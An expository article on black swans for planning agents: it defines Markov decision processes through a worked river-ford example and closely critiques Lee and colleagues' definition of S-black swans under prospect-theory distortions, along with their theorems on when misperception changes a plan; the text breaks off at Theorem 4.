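# Black swans for planning agents: catastrophe under a plan that was optimal in a wrong model

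## Planning agents, wrong models and the idea of a black swan

A planning agent is a person or program that chooses actions by using a model of the world to work out what each course of action would lead to. Route-finding software does this, and so does an investor with a spreadsheet. Even a flawless calculation can lead to disaster if the model is wrong about a rare outcome, either giving it no probability or greatly understating the loss it would bring. Since Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *The Black Swan* (2007), writers on risk have called such outcomes black swans. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn to act from rewards, have tried to define the term mathematically.

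### The Markov decision process

A planning problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent collects rewards. It may be infinite, in which case $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as an effective horizon.

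A driver goes home every evening by one of two roads. The road over the bridge takes 25 minutes. The other takes 10 but crosses a ford, and on one crossing in a thousand the river carries the car away. The driver can be in one of three states: at the fork, in the river, or no longer driving. At the fork, the driver can choose the ford, with a reward of −10, or the bridge, with a reward of −25. The river has a reward of −100,000, which is catastrophic under any sensible severity threshold, and it leads to the third state, where every reward is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the effective horizon is 100 days.

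A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the odds of each action, for every state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it brings:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

Always taking the bridge has a value of −25/0.01, or −2,500. Always taking the ford has a value of about −9,918.

Visitation probability measures how often, with discounting, a policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there:

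$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Chi and colleagues call this quantity the discounted occupancy, while *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses the same formula and calls it visitation. A policy's value is the sum of visitation probability times reward over all state-action pairs, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) can therefore treat the search for the best policy as a search for the best visitation frequencies. Under the ford policy, the river has a visitation probability of about 0.0009 but accounts for nine-tenths of the expected loss.

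Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen policy. For the driver who always takes the ford, it is 9,918 minus 2,500, or 7,418. Both values are for the real environment. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) adds up regret over repeated episodes and also measures it in the true MDP rather than in the learner's current model.

### The true model, the perceived model and two kinds of error

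The figures so far come from the true model, which consists of the transition probabilities and rewards that govern the environment. The driver plans with a perceived model instead, which has the same form but may contain wrong numbers. Suppose the driver has never heard of an accident at the ford and so gives one a probability of zero. In the perceived model, the ford policy is then worth −1,000 and the bridge policy −2,500, so the driver takes the ford every evening. This is a good-faith plan, meaning a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal in the perceived model. Its regret is zero in the perceived model and 7,418 in the true model. A driver with the right probability would make the same choice if he believed that a car in the river meant only a 40-minute delay and minor water damage.

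A model can contain wrong numbers because the planner had too little data. Chi and colleagues describe the most natural procedure for a planner that must learn its model. The planner draws $N$ samples of what happens after each action in each state, sets each transition probability to the observed frequency, and computes the best policy for the resulting MDP as if that MDP were the real one. An outcome absent from the sample gets a probability of zero.

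If the driver consults a log of 500 crossings, there is a 61% chance that it contains no accident. With 5,000 crossings, the chance falls below 1%. A single accident in either log is enough to make the bridge the better choice. This is estimation error, which can be deadly but shrinks with more data.

That reassurance depends on the samples coming from the true transition probabilities. Suppose that drivers fill in the log when they get home. Drivers swept away by the river never do, so the log contains no accidents, whether it covers 500 crossings or five million. More data makes the planner more confident without reducing its error. This is called misspecification, which occurs when the data are distorted before they reach the planner, or when the planner considers only a family of models that does not contain the true one.

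The second form is common in statistics. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020), in *Dragons, black swans and decisions*, describe analysts who assume a bell-shaped normal distribution when the real one has much heavier tails. They say that a normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, differ by two orders of magnitude at four sigma. A Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, so this figure must compare the heights of the two standard curves four units from the centre, which differ by a factor of about 140. An analyst who fits only normal curves will get a normal curve no matter how much data they have.

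Some cases are hard to assign to either kind of error. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the example of an engineer who designs levees from the record of past floods. The observed frequencies give any flood worse than the worst on record a probability of zero. The same method would have ruled out that record flood before it happened, and updating the model after each new record only moves the point beyond which it assigns zero probability. In terms of probability this looks like estimation error, since the observed frequencies do converge on the true ones. But Taleb's point is that this convergence applies to probabilities, not to expected losses. When the tail is heavy, floods worse than the record can account for much of the expected harm despite their small probability, and a planner who waits for data on them may wait too long.

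*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that first perceives the environment, possibly with distortion, and then estimates a model from what it has perceived. The paper proves that with longer experience, the estimated value of a policy approaches its perceived value. Under certain conditions on the distortion, however, the gap between perceived and true value never closes.

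### Taleb's three marks, and who is surprised

In "On the Plumage of Birds", the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb gives a black swan three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility", and it has an extreme impact. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable.

Only the second of these is plausibly a property of the event alone, and even that depends on who bears the harm. An event is always unexpected to someone in particular. Taleb says the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, and in his later book the same event is a black swan for the turkey and a white swan for the butcher. Ale and colleagues make the same point about actual black swans. The birds surprised the Dutch captain Willem de Vlamingh when he met them in Australia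 in 1697, but they didn't surprise the people who lived there, for whom the arrival of tall white humans was a black swan.

Europeans could imagine a black swan but gave it a probability of zero, a distinction that matters for the definition. Ale and colleagues hold instead that the idea had never occurred to Europeans. But Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, quotes the Roman poet Juvenal, who in about 82 AD used a black swan as an ironic figure for something rare. Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, also record that another Dutch skipper, Antony Caen, reported sightings in 1636 and met with scepticism at home.

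Santoli and Siebenbrunner nonetheless treat unimaginability as the essence of a black swan. They write $B(x)$ for "event $x$ is a black swan" and $\chi(x)$ for "a given observer can imagine $x$", and define $B(x)$ as $\neg\chi(x)$, so the definition depends on the observer. They drop hindsight, Taleb's third criterion, as inessential. They derive from two axioms that black swans must occur. The first is that an event occurs that is so bad the observer can imagine nothing worse. The second is that for every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs. By the second axiom, something worse than the event in the first axiom occurs, and by the first axiom the observer cannot imagine it, so it is a black swan.

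The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the second axiom, which is hard to accept for an ordinary planning problem. If events are state-action pairs and there are finitely many of them, one has the lowest reward and no event is worse. The definition also requires no minimum harm, so a trivial event that nobody could have imagined would count. Their contrast with Knightian uncertainty, in which a decision maker knows the possible outcomes and payoffs but not the probabilities, still holds. Cautious rules, such as choosing the action with the least bad worst case, work under Knightian uncertainty but cannot take account of an outcome that the decision maker has not listed.

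Hammond similarly distinguishes events outside a model from events that the model includes but gives a very low probability, which Taleb calls grey swans. He does not regard leaving events out as a sign of carelessness, since "all useful models are incompletely specified". Lee and colleagues observe that adding an unperceived state to the agent's list, with zero probability of ever reaching it, does not change the agent's decisions. This allows an MDP to represent states the agent has not imagined. A missing state and an impossible one therefore have the same effect on the choice of plan. Repairing the model, however, means adding the state in the first case and changing its probability in the second.

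A planner can imagine an event and still round its low probability down to zero. Ale and colleagues complain that decision makers habitually treat the improbable as impossible. They cite a chance of about one in five million that a given flight will crash, which comes to about seven crashes a year over some 37 million flights (they print nine). They also suspect that managers like the term black swan because it excuses them. In many accidents somebody did know of the danger, because a memo had circulated or an engineer had given a warning, as with the seals on the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger. Anyone who calls an event unexpected therefore has to say which planner's model is in question, since another model in the same organisation may have been right.

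Taleb calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe misreading of his idea, and considers an objective probabilistic model of one impossible. This objection is strong against a definition based on the event alone, but much weaker against one that compares two models, one of which belongs to the observer, because the answer then depends on the observer. Applying such a definition still requires someone to write down the true model, which the agent in trouble cannot do. The definition is therefore useful to a designer testing an agent in a known environment, or to an investigator afterwards, but the agent cannot use it as a warning.

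### Changing and unchanging environments

An MDP is stationary if its transition probabilities and rewards are the same at every step, and non-stationary otherwise. The ford in the example is stationary even though the river rises and falls, because the chance of losing the car is one in a thousand every evening. It would be non-stationary if the crossing were perfectly safe until an upstream dam began to release water on day 200.

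According to Lee and colleagues, most algorithmic work on preventing black swans assumes that they come from environments of the second sort. They cite six papers, on subjects that include Indian stock prices and health care during the pandemic, but no survey, so "most" is their judgement. The assumption is natural, because a model that was accurate can fail when the world changes, and the obvious remedy is to watch for change and relearn quickly. This could help the driver who faces the dam, but not the driver in the original example, because the river was equally dangerous every evening and there was no change to detect.

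The line between the two kinds of environment depends partly on how the modeller defines the states. If the state includes the position of the dam's gates, with fixed probabilities for their opening, the river is stationary again, though a driver who cannot see the gates is no better off. The alternative view is also not entirely new. Taleb's prologue locates the origin of black swans in the gap "between what you know and what you think you know". That gap can exist without any change in the world, as it did when black swans lived in Australia but Europeans believed all swans were white.

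Lee and colleagues hypothesize that a black swan can arise in an environment that never changes, solely because the planner's model of it is wrong. In such a case, which they call an S-black swan, the planner misperceives both an event's reward and its likelihood.

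## The definition by Lee, Park, Abel and Jin

In *A Black Swan Hypothesis in Markov Decision Process via Irrationality*, Lee, Abel and colleagues (2024) traced every black swan to misperception, either of how the world changes over time or of a world that stays the same. In 2025, at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Lee and colleagues presented a narrower version of the hypothesis, that black swans can also arise from misperceiving a world that stays the same. A single convincing example would establish that, and the driver at the ford may already be one. The definition that accompanies the hypothesis matters more, because it determines which disasters count as black swans.

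Lee and colleagues call the agent a human and its behaviour irrational, meaning that it acts rationally on a false belief. Their mathematics does not require the agent to be human.

### Three models of one environment

The framework contains three MDPs. The ground MDP, $\mathcal{M}$, is the true model. The agent perceives it as the human MDP, $\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}$, which has the same states and actions but may have different rewards and probabilities. The agent estimates $\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}$ from its experience and plans with the estimate, which is called the human-estimation MDP, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}^{\dagger}$.

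For the driver, $\mathcal{M}$ includes the one-in-a-thousand chance that the river carries the car away. If drivers fill in the log only when they get home, even an endless log would contain no accidents, and $\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}$ is the model of the ford based on that endless log. $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}^{\dagger}$ is the model the driver estimates from the 500 entries he has read. Lee and colleagues call the difference between $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}$ the perception gap, and the difference between $\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}$ and $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}^{\dagger}$ the estimation gap. More entries close only the estimation gap. The definition of an S-black swan uses only $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}$, as if the agent had unlimited data, so here the perceived model is $\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}$.

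Two functions turn the true model into the perceived one. The function $u$ maps each true reward to a perceived reward, and $w$ does the same for probabilities. Lee and colleagues apply $w$ to visitation probabilities rather than transition probabilities because the event they want to define is a state-action pair. They support this choice with a lemma that any such distortion has the same effect as a function $h$ that replaces some states with others in the agent's record of its experience.

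### The distortion functions

Both functions come from cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. List the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best as $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. If all of them are losses, the theory gives the choice the value

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u(x_i)\Big[w\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{i}p_j\Big)-w\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}p_j\Big)\Big]$$

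An outcome's weight is the amount it adds to the distorted running total. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments*, a talk on the paper, that they distort running totals instead of single probabilities so that the weights still add up to one. Under the definition, an agent perceives an outcome as impossible when its weight is zero, meaning that it leaves the distorted total unchanged.

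For losses, the function $u^-$ is nondecreasing and convex, with a slope greater than 1 near zero, so small losses feel larger to the agent than they are. Each further unit of loss adds less than the one before, so a large enough loss can feel smaller than it is. The function $w^-$ runs from 0 to 1 and crosses the diagonal at some probability $b$. Its slope increases up to $b$ and decreases after it, so the agent understates small cumulative probabilities of loss. For gains, $u^+$ is concave with a slope of at most 1 near zero, and $w^+$ bends the opposite way to $w^-$, so the agent overstates small probabilities.

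The shape of $w^-$ doesn't fit the example that Lee and colleagues use in the talk to introduce the theory. A customer faces a 1% risk of losing 1,000 and can insure against it for 15. The expected loss is only 10, but they say cumulative prospect theory predicts that most people would pay. With the functions in the paper, the customer would refuse if 1% lies below $b$. The risk would then get a weight of less than 1%, and since $u^-$ is convex, a loss of 1,000 feels at most 67 times as bad as a loss of 15. The risk would therefore feel at most two-thirds as bad as the premium. People who buy the insurance must overweight small probabilities of loss, whereas an S-black swan requires an agent that gives them no weight. Whether people overweight these probabilities or ignore them is an empirical question.

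Applying $w$ to visitation probabilities also produces an odd perceived model. Suppose $w^-$ erases the river, which has a visitation probability of 0.0009 under the ford policy. The state in which the driver no longer drives has a visitation probability of about 0.09 and a reward of zero, so $w^+$ applies to it and it remains in the perceived model. The driver therefore expects his evening trips to end at some point but foresees nothing that could end them. A driver who had left accidents out of his transition probabilities would expect neither an accident nor an end to his trips.

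### High risk and rare

Definition 4 covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Sort the visitation probabilities under a policy $\pi$ from smallest to largest, $P^{\pi}_{[1]}\le P^{\pi}_{[2]}\le\dots$, and let $I$ be the position of the pair $(s,a)$ in that list. Given the distortion functions, a large constant $C$ and a positive constant $\epsilon$, the pair is an S-black swan if it meets two conditions:

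$$\text{1. (high-risk)}\quad R(s,a)-u^-(R(s,a))<-C$$

$$\text{2. (rare)}\quad w^-\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{I}P^{\pi}_{[j]}\Big)=w^-\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{I-1}P^{\pi}_{[j]}\Big),\quad\text{yet}\quad 0<P^{\pi}_{[I]}<\epsilon$$

The first condition requires the true reward to be more than $C$ below the perceived reward. The second requires the pair's true visitation probability to be positive but smaller than $\epsilon$, while the agent assigns the pair zero probability. The definition omits Taleb's third criterion, that people construct explanations for the event, because Lee and colleagues regard this as a matter of what happens after it.

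Lee and colleagues' descriptions in words are less reliable than their formulas. In the first version's informal definition, people assess the reward "in a pessimistic manner", but condition 1 requires them to be optimistic. In the talk, Lee and colleagues describe the condition as an overestimation of the event's loss, but the agent overestimates the reward and underestimates the loss.

Tversky and Kahneman's estimates provide numbers for an example. They fitted the loss function

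$$u^-(x)=-2.25\,(-x)^{0.88}$$

A loss of 10,000 then feels like a loss of about 7,450, so the difference in condition 1 is −10,000 + 7,450, or −2,550. Suppose $C$ is 2,000, $\epsilon$ is 0.001, and $w^-$ is zero for cumulative probabilities up to 0.005 and rises after that. If the agent visits the pair with probability 0.0004, and no other pair in the environment is rarer or worse, the cumulative probability is still below 0.005 after the pair is added, so $w^-$ is still zero. Both conditions hold, and the pair is an S-black swan. If $C$ were 3,000, it would not be one. Lee and colleagues treat $C$ and $\epsilon$ as given and offer no rule for choosing them.

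The flat stretch in this example is an assumption that the paper's requirements seem to forbid. If the slope of $w^-$ strictly increases from zero up to $b$, it is positive at every probability above zero in that range. Every loss with a positive probability then adds to the distorted total, so condition 2 can never hold. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for probabilities would not produce an S-black swan either, because it rises everywhere. The requirement must mean that the slope never decreases before $b$, which allows a slope of zero at the start.

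Definition 5 extends the idea to continuous states and actions. It assumes that each reward belongs to exactly one state-action pair, so that the reward identifies the event. Let $r$ be the pair's true reward, $p(r)$ the probability of that reward under the policy, and $F(r)$ the total probability of rewards no higher than $r$. Condition 1 stays as it was, and condition 2 becomes

$$p(r)\,(w^-)'\big(F(r)\big)=0,\quad\text{although}\quad 0<p(r)<\epsilon$$

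The derivative $(w^-)'$ replaces the difference between two running totals, and it is zero where $w^-$ is flat. But when rewards vary continuously, the probability of any exact reward is zero, so no pair satisfies the second half of the condition. The definition works only if individual rewards have nonzero probability or if $p(r)$ is a density. If $p(r)$ is a density, $\epsilon$ is a limit on that density, and whether a distribution satisfies the condition can depend on the unit of reward.

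### Dollars, cents and thousands

The unit of reward also affects condition 1. With Tversky and Kahneman's function, the felt loss equals the true loss at about 860 units. Smaller losses feel larger than they are and cannot satisfy the condition for any positive $C$.

Suppose the loss of 10,000 is in dollars. If the designer counts rewards in thousands of dollars, they enter the loss as 10, and the function returns 17.07, or about \$17,070. The agent then overstates the loss, so there is no black swan. If the designer counts in cents, they enter 1,000,000, and the function returns a felt loss of about \$4,290, which is a larger understatement than before. Changing $C$ along with the unit does not help, because with thousands of dollars the agent overstates the loss instead of understating it.

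Multiplying all rewards in an MDP by the same positive number does not change the best policy, so the environment provides no basis for choosing one unit of reward over another. One could fix a unit for the factor of 2.25 and adjust the factor whenever the unit changes, which would keep the verdicts the same. The factor cannot be used for condition 1 until someone chooses that unit.

Tversky and Kahneman did not need to set the scale of $u$, because in their theory multiplying $u$ by a constant, for gains and losses alike, multiplies the value of every option by that constant and leaves every choice unchanged. So although a person's choices can show how bad one loss feels compared with another loss or with a gain, they cannot show whether a loss of 10,000 feels like more or less than 10,000, which is the comparison in condition 1. The requirements on the slopes of $u$ near zero narrow down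 the scale somewhat, but Tversky and Kahneman's function doesn't fully meet them, because its branch for gains, $x^{0.88}$, has an infinite slope at zero, where the paper allows at most 1.

### Sorting black swans by time

Lee and colleagues write black swans as triples $(s,a,t)$, so each has a time $t$. In the first version of the paper, a black swan is spatial over an interval if $(s,a,t)$ is a black swan at every moment $t$ in that interval, and temporal if at one or more moments it is not. The S in S-black swan comes from "spatial", which is still used in the conference abstract. In the first version, Lee and colleagues list COVID-19 and earthquakes as temporal, and the Brexit vote, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the war between Russia and Ukraine as spatial. They do not explain there how to check that the world was stationary in the spatial cases.

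According to Proposition 1, every black swan is spatial over some interval. This is true but weak, because the interval can be a single moment. For example, suppose the ford is safe until a dam upstream begins to release water on day 200, and a driver never learns of the dam. The black swan is temporal over days 1 to 300 but spatial over days 200 to 300. Even if the dam opened for only one evening, the event would be spatial over that evening. COVID-19 becomes spatial in the same way. The same proposition would hold for any property that something has at some moment, so it gives no evidence that black swans tend to arise in unchanging environments.

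An example given with the proposition is harder to follow. Lee and colleagues say that if an environment changes at every step, one cannot identify a black swan as spatial or temporal over an interval longer than one step. But the two definitions are exact opposites, so every black swan is one or the other over any interval. Perhaps Lee and colleagues mean that which one it is depends on what the changes are.

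The sorting rule also depends on whether the agent learns. Suppose the river never changes, but on day 50 a neighbour tells the driver about the accidents. The river is a black swan before day 50 but not after, which makes it temporal over the whole period. Lee and colleagues state that every black swan in a stationary environment is spatial. This is true only if the agent's perception also stays fixed. They mention a static perception in an assumption elsewhere in the paper, but their account of Lehman Brothers, in which only the investors' perception changed, does not satisfy that assumption.

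### An agent that knows how bad it would be

If an agent perceives a pair as impossible, the pair's perceived reward has zero weight in the perceived value of the policy. The agent therefore makes the same plan whether it thinks the outcome would be annoying or ruinous. Under Condition 1, however, whether the pair counts as a black swan depends on how bad the agent thinks the outcome would be.

Suppose the operators of a nuclear plant know exactly what a meltdown would cost but are sure their reactor cannot melt down. Their perceived reward for a meltdown equals the true reward, so the difference in condition 1 is zero and the meltdown isn't an S-black swan. If the same operators also thought a meltdown would be cheap to clean up, it could become one, even though they would run the plant the same way.

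In the opening example, the driver who rules out an accident fails condition 1 if he knows how bad one would be, and the driver who expects only a short delay fails condition 2. Only a driver who makes both mistakes meets the definition, though all three take the ford every evening and face the same chance of losing the car.

With Tversky and Kahneman's loss function, the driver chooses wrongly because of the error in the probability. He perceives the river's reward of −100,000 as about −56,500. With correct probabilities, he would still take the bridge, which he would value at about −3,820, against about −6,640 for the ford. When he gives the accident no weight, he values the ford at about −1,710 and takes it. Correcting only his view of the loss would not help, because the ford would still look better, at −1,000 against −2,500 for the bridge.

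This makes "safe perception", Lee and colleagues' term for distortion functions that leave no S-black swans in the environment, a weaker guarantee than the name suggests. In the talk, they note that perception is safe if $u^-(r)$ is less than $r+C$ for every reward. Condition 1 then fails everywhere. By this standard, giving the operators an accurate estimate of how bad a meltdown would be can make their perception safe, even if they still think a meltdown cannot happen.

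Condition 1 is easier to defend as a test of severity, because the same function $u^-$ applies to all losses and, beyond a certain size, the gap between a loss and its felt value grows with the loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's function and $C$ at 1,000, the condition picks out exactly the losses greater than about 5,170. But a simpler way to exclude minor losses is to require the true reward to lie below a severity threshold. That test would count the operators' meltdown regardless of how bad they think it is.

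States the agent has never imagined raise the same problem. Lee and colleagues add such a state to the perceived model as an impossible one and leave its reward at the true value. Condition 1 then fails, so the definition excludes outcomes that nobody thought of, which are what most people mean by black swans.

A looser definition avoids this. In the Alignment Forum's *black swans*, a short reference entry on a website for AI alignment research, a black swan is a high-impact event that is hard to predict, or one that a model does not account for and that makes the model break down. Neither version depends on how bad the agent thinks the event would be. According to the entry, the event also need not have a low probability, whereas condition 2 excludes any pair with a visitation probability of $\epsilon$ or more. An agent that considers a frequent disaster impossible makes a worse mistake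 than one that overlooks a rare disaster, but only the second mistake can meet Definition 4. We can't assume that the first agent would soon notice its error, because in this framework more experience does not close the perception gap.

### Ordering by probability or by reward

Condition 2 depends on the order in which pairs are added to the running total. Definition 4 adds them from rarest to most frequent, and Definition 5 from lowest reward to highest. The order makes no difference for the driver who always takes the ford, because the river is both the rarest and the lowest-reward pair he visits. Under either definition, the total is 0.0009 after the river is added.

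Suppose the model also includes twenty places along the ford road where a deer may hold him up briefly, each with a small loss and a visitation probability of 0.0005. Let $w^-$ again be flat up to 0.005. If the order is by reward, the river still comes first and the driver perceives it as impossible. If the order is by probability, the deer come first, and their probabilities add up to 0.01, which is past the flat stretch before the river is added. The accident is therefore an S-black swan by Definition 5 but not by Definition 4, although the deer have nothing to do with the danger.

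The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the rarest pair in an environment has a visitation probability of 0.001 and a large, understated loss, while another pair has a probability of 0.02 and a still larger loss. The first pair is an S-black swan under Definition 4 but not under Definition 5, because the total probability has already reached 0.02 when that pair is added.

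The ordering in Definition 4 is probably a mistake. An appendix gives a formula for the perceived value that multiplies the $i$-th lowest reward by a weight based on the $i$-th lowest probability, although the two may belong to different pairs. If nothing is distorted, the formula should return the true value. The driver's problem has four pairs: taking the ford, taking the bridge, being in the river, and no longer driving. The true value of always taking the ford is −9,918, but the formula gives about −91 because it matches the river's reward with the probability of taking the bridge, which is zero.

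Cumulative prospect theory ranks outcomes by how good they are, so ordering them by reward must be correct. If Definition 4 also orders them by reward, the two definitions agree for any $w^-$ that starts flat and then rises, except perhaps at the point where the flat stretch ends.

Even then, $\epsilon$ limits the probability of a single pair, which depends on how finely the model divides the world. A robot that treats every camera image as a separate state almost never visits the same state twice, so nearly everything it does counts as rare. In such a model, the flat stretch of $w^-$ mostly determines what counts as a black swan, because it applies to the combined probability of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one.

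### Which policy?

The conditions contain a visitation probability $P^{\pi}$, but the definition leaves the policy $\pi$ unspecified. The river meets condition 2 under a policy of always taking the ford, but not under one of always taking the bridge, because its visitation probability is then zero. Lee and colleagues still refer to the set of all S-black swans in an environment without naming a policy.

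Suppose roadworks increase the travel time on the ford road to 30 minutes, and the driver knows this. He still believes that an accident is impossible and would do little harm, but he takes the bridge because it is quicker. His mistake about the river now does no harm, but the river remains an S-black swan for a policy he has no reason to follow. If the definition allows any policy, the set of S-black swans includes dangers that an agent would meet only by acting against its own interests as it understands them.

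In the introduction to the first version, Lee and colleagues describe spatial black swans more narrowly, as the risks that an agent meets when it carries out a policy that is optimal according to its misperception. Definition 4 leaves out the optimality condition, but we can easily restore it by requiring $\pi$ to be a good-faith plan with $\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}$ as the perceived model. The river is then an S-black swan for a driver who makes both mistakes and takes the ford because it looks quicker, and it stops being one when the roadworks send him over the bridge.

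## When misperception changes the plan: five theorems

The roadworks example shows that a driver can be badly wrong about the river and still take the right road. Lee and colleagues prove three theorems about when a distorted model leads to a different plan. A fourth theorem is about the gap between a policy's perceived and true values, and a fifth is about how soon the agent meets an S-black swan. Theorems 1 and 3 hold with small qualifications. Theorem 2 needs an assumption that the talk on the paper leaves out. The lower bound in Theorem 4 and the formula in Theorem 5 are wrong as stated.

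The first three theorems use a simpler distortion of the model than the definition does. The function $u$ changes the rewards as before, but $w$ now changes the transition probabilities instead of the visitation probabilities. The theorems compare the best policy in the resulting MDP, $\mathcal{M}_d$, with the best policy in the true model.

### One decision

According to Theorem 1, an agent that makes only one decision has the same best policy in both models. With no later steps, an action's value is just its reward, $R(s,a)$. Since $u$ never decreases, the action with the highest true reward also has the highest perceived reward. In the talk, Lee and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive and suggest that a short horizon may reduce the impact of human irrationality.

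However, this protection depends on state and action together determining the reward. Suppose one action loses 100 for certain, while another loses either 210 or nothing, depending on a coin toss. The toss has an expected loss of 105, so the certain loss is better. An agent that applies Tversky and Kahneman's loss function to each outcome feels the certain loss as about 129 and the toss as about 124, so it wrongly chooses the toss, even though it makes only one decision and has the right probabilities.

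Theorem 1 can cover this case only if the modeller replaces the toss with its average of −105 before the agent perceives it. Otherwise the modeller has to represent the two results as separate states, which adds a second step. The talk does this with the insurance example, presenting it as a two-step MDP with three states. The example therefore doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, although the talk gives it as the reason the theorem is surprising.

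Ties are a smaller problem. The requirements on $u^-$ allow it to be flat, and because $u^-$ is convex, any flat part lies where the losses are largest. For example, an agent might perceive every loss above 500 as 1,000, and so treat a loss of 600 the same as a loss of 60,000. The better action is still among those it considers best, but the worse action ties with it. Theorem 1 guarantees the right choice only if $u$ is strictly increasing.

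### Two states

Theorem 2 extends the result to any number of steps if the environment has only two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The proof starts from the last decision, where Theorem 1 applies, and works backwards. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ at time $t$ and acting optimally afterwards. The difference between two actions is then

$$Q_t(s,a)-Q_t(s,a')=\big[R_t(s,a)-R_t(s,a')\big]+\big[P(s_1|s,a)-P(s_1|s,a')\big]\big[V_{t+1}(s_1)-V_{t+1}(s_2)\big]$$

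The proof drops the first bracket by assuming that every reward before the last step is zero. The section reference for this assumption is missing its number, and the talk's version of the theorem leaves out the assumption.

Without the first bracket, the better action is the one more likely to lead to the better state. If $w$ is strictly increasing and the two distorted probabilities still add up to one, that action also looks better to the agent, so the theorem is correct.

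It fails if earlier rewards can differ. Suppose an agent in state B has two decisions to make. Action $x$ pays 0 and leads to state G, where every action pays 13. Action $y$ pays 6 and leaves the agent in B. Starting with $x$ earns 13 in total and starting with $y$ earns at most 12, so $x$ is the right first action. Now let $u(r)=\ln(1+r)$, which meets the paper's requirements for gains. The perceived totals are 2.64 for $x$ and 3.89 for $y$, so the agent chooses $y$.

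All transitions in this example are certain, so $w$ has no effect. The choice changes because $u$ shrinks one reward of 13 by more than it shrinks two rewards of 6. The same effect makes an agent too willing to accept a single large loss. Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, a hundred losses of 25 feel like a total of about 3,820, while one loss of 4,600 feels like about 3,760. The agent would take the single loss, though the hundred small ones add up to only 2,500.

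Distorted probabilities can also change the plan when there are two states, as in the ford example. The states are "has a car" and "has lost the car", and there are two steps. On the first, the driver takes the ford or the bridge, with the same costs and risk as before. On the second, a driver who still has the car gets 0 and one who has lost it gets −100,000. The true values are −110 for the ford and −25 for the bridge. A driver who rounds the risk down to zero values the ford at −10 and takes it.

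Even the corrected theorem has little to do with S-black swans. An S-black swan requires $w^-$ to have a flat stretch, but the corrected theorem requires $w$ to strictly increase, so an agent it applies to has no S-black swans. If the ford and the bridge cost the same, a driver with a flat $w^-$ sees no difference between them and may take either.

In the talk, Lee and colleagues take Theorem 2 to suggest that an agent needs relatively little information to act well when there are few states. The ford example suggests that the number of different totals an agent can end up with matters more than the number of states. The two-state version has three possible totals (−10, −25 and −100,010), because the penalty for each road counts as well as the final state.

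### Three states

In larger state spaces, distorting the probabilities can change the best policy (Theorem 3). The proof uses a two-step problem with three states and final rewards $R_1\le R_2\le R_3$. Lee and colleagues suppose that the distorted and undistorted agents agree whatever these rewards are, and conclude that $w(p)=p$, meaning there is no distortion. They state this conclusion without deriving it.

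A shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose one action leads to the middle state for certain, while the other leads to the worst state with probability $p$ and to the best state otherwise. Like the paper's proof, this argument leaves the rewards undistorted. The gamble's true and perceived values are

$$R_3-p\,(R_3-R_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_3-w(p)\,(R_3-R_1)$$

If $w(p)$ differs from $p$ and $R_1$ differs from $R_3$, these two values differ from each other. The agent then chooses wrongly whenever $R_2$ lies between them.

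Suppose the certain reward is 0 and the gamble offers a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −200. The gamble's expected value is −1.01, so the agent should refuse it. If the agent perceives the 1% as zero and leaves the 99% unchanged, the expected value appears to be +0.99. If it also adds the missing 1% to the chance of the gain, as in the proof, the expected value appears to be +1. The agent can make the same mistake by underestimating the chance of the loss without ignoring it completely. If its perceived probabilities add up to one, it accepts the gamble whenever it perceives the chance of losing 200 as less than 1 in 201, about half the true figure.

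The theorem allows for distortions that leave a plan unchanged. If the possible loss were 0.5 instead of 200, the gamble would be worth taking with or without the distortion. The result also applies to overstated risks. An agent that overstates small probabilities will turn down some gambles it should accept. A customer who pays 15 to insure against an expected loss of 10 makes the same sort of mistake.

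The loss from the wrong choice is at most $|p-w(p)|\,(R_3-R_1)$. In the example, this limit is 2.01 and the actual loss is 1.01. If the worst outcome were −200,000, the same error about a 1% probability would cause a loss of about 1,999.

### More data and a lasting error

Theorem 4 is about the value of a single policy and returns to the models used in the definition. With more data, the estimated value converges to the perceived value:

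$$V^{\pi}_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}^{\dagger}}(s)\to V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(s)$$

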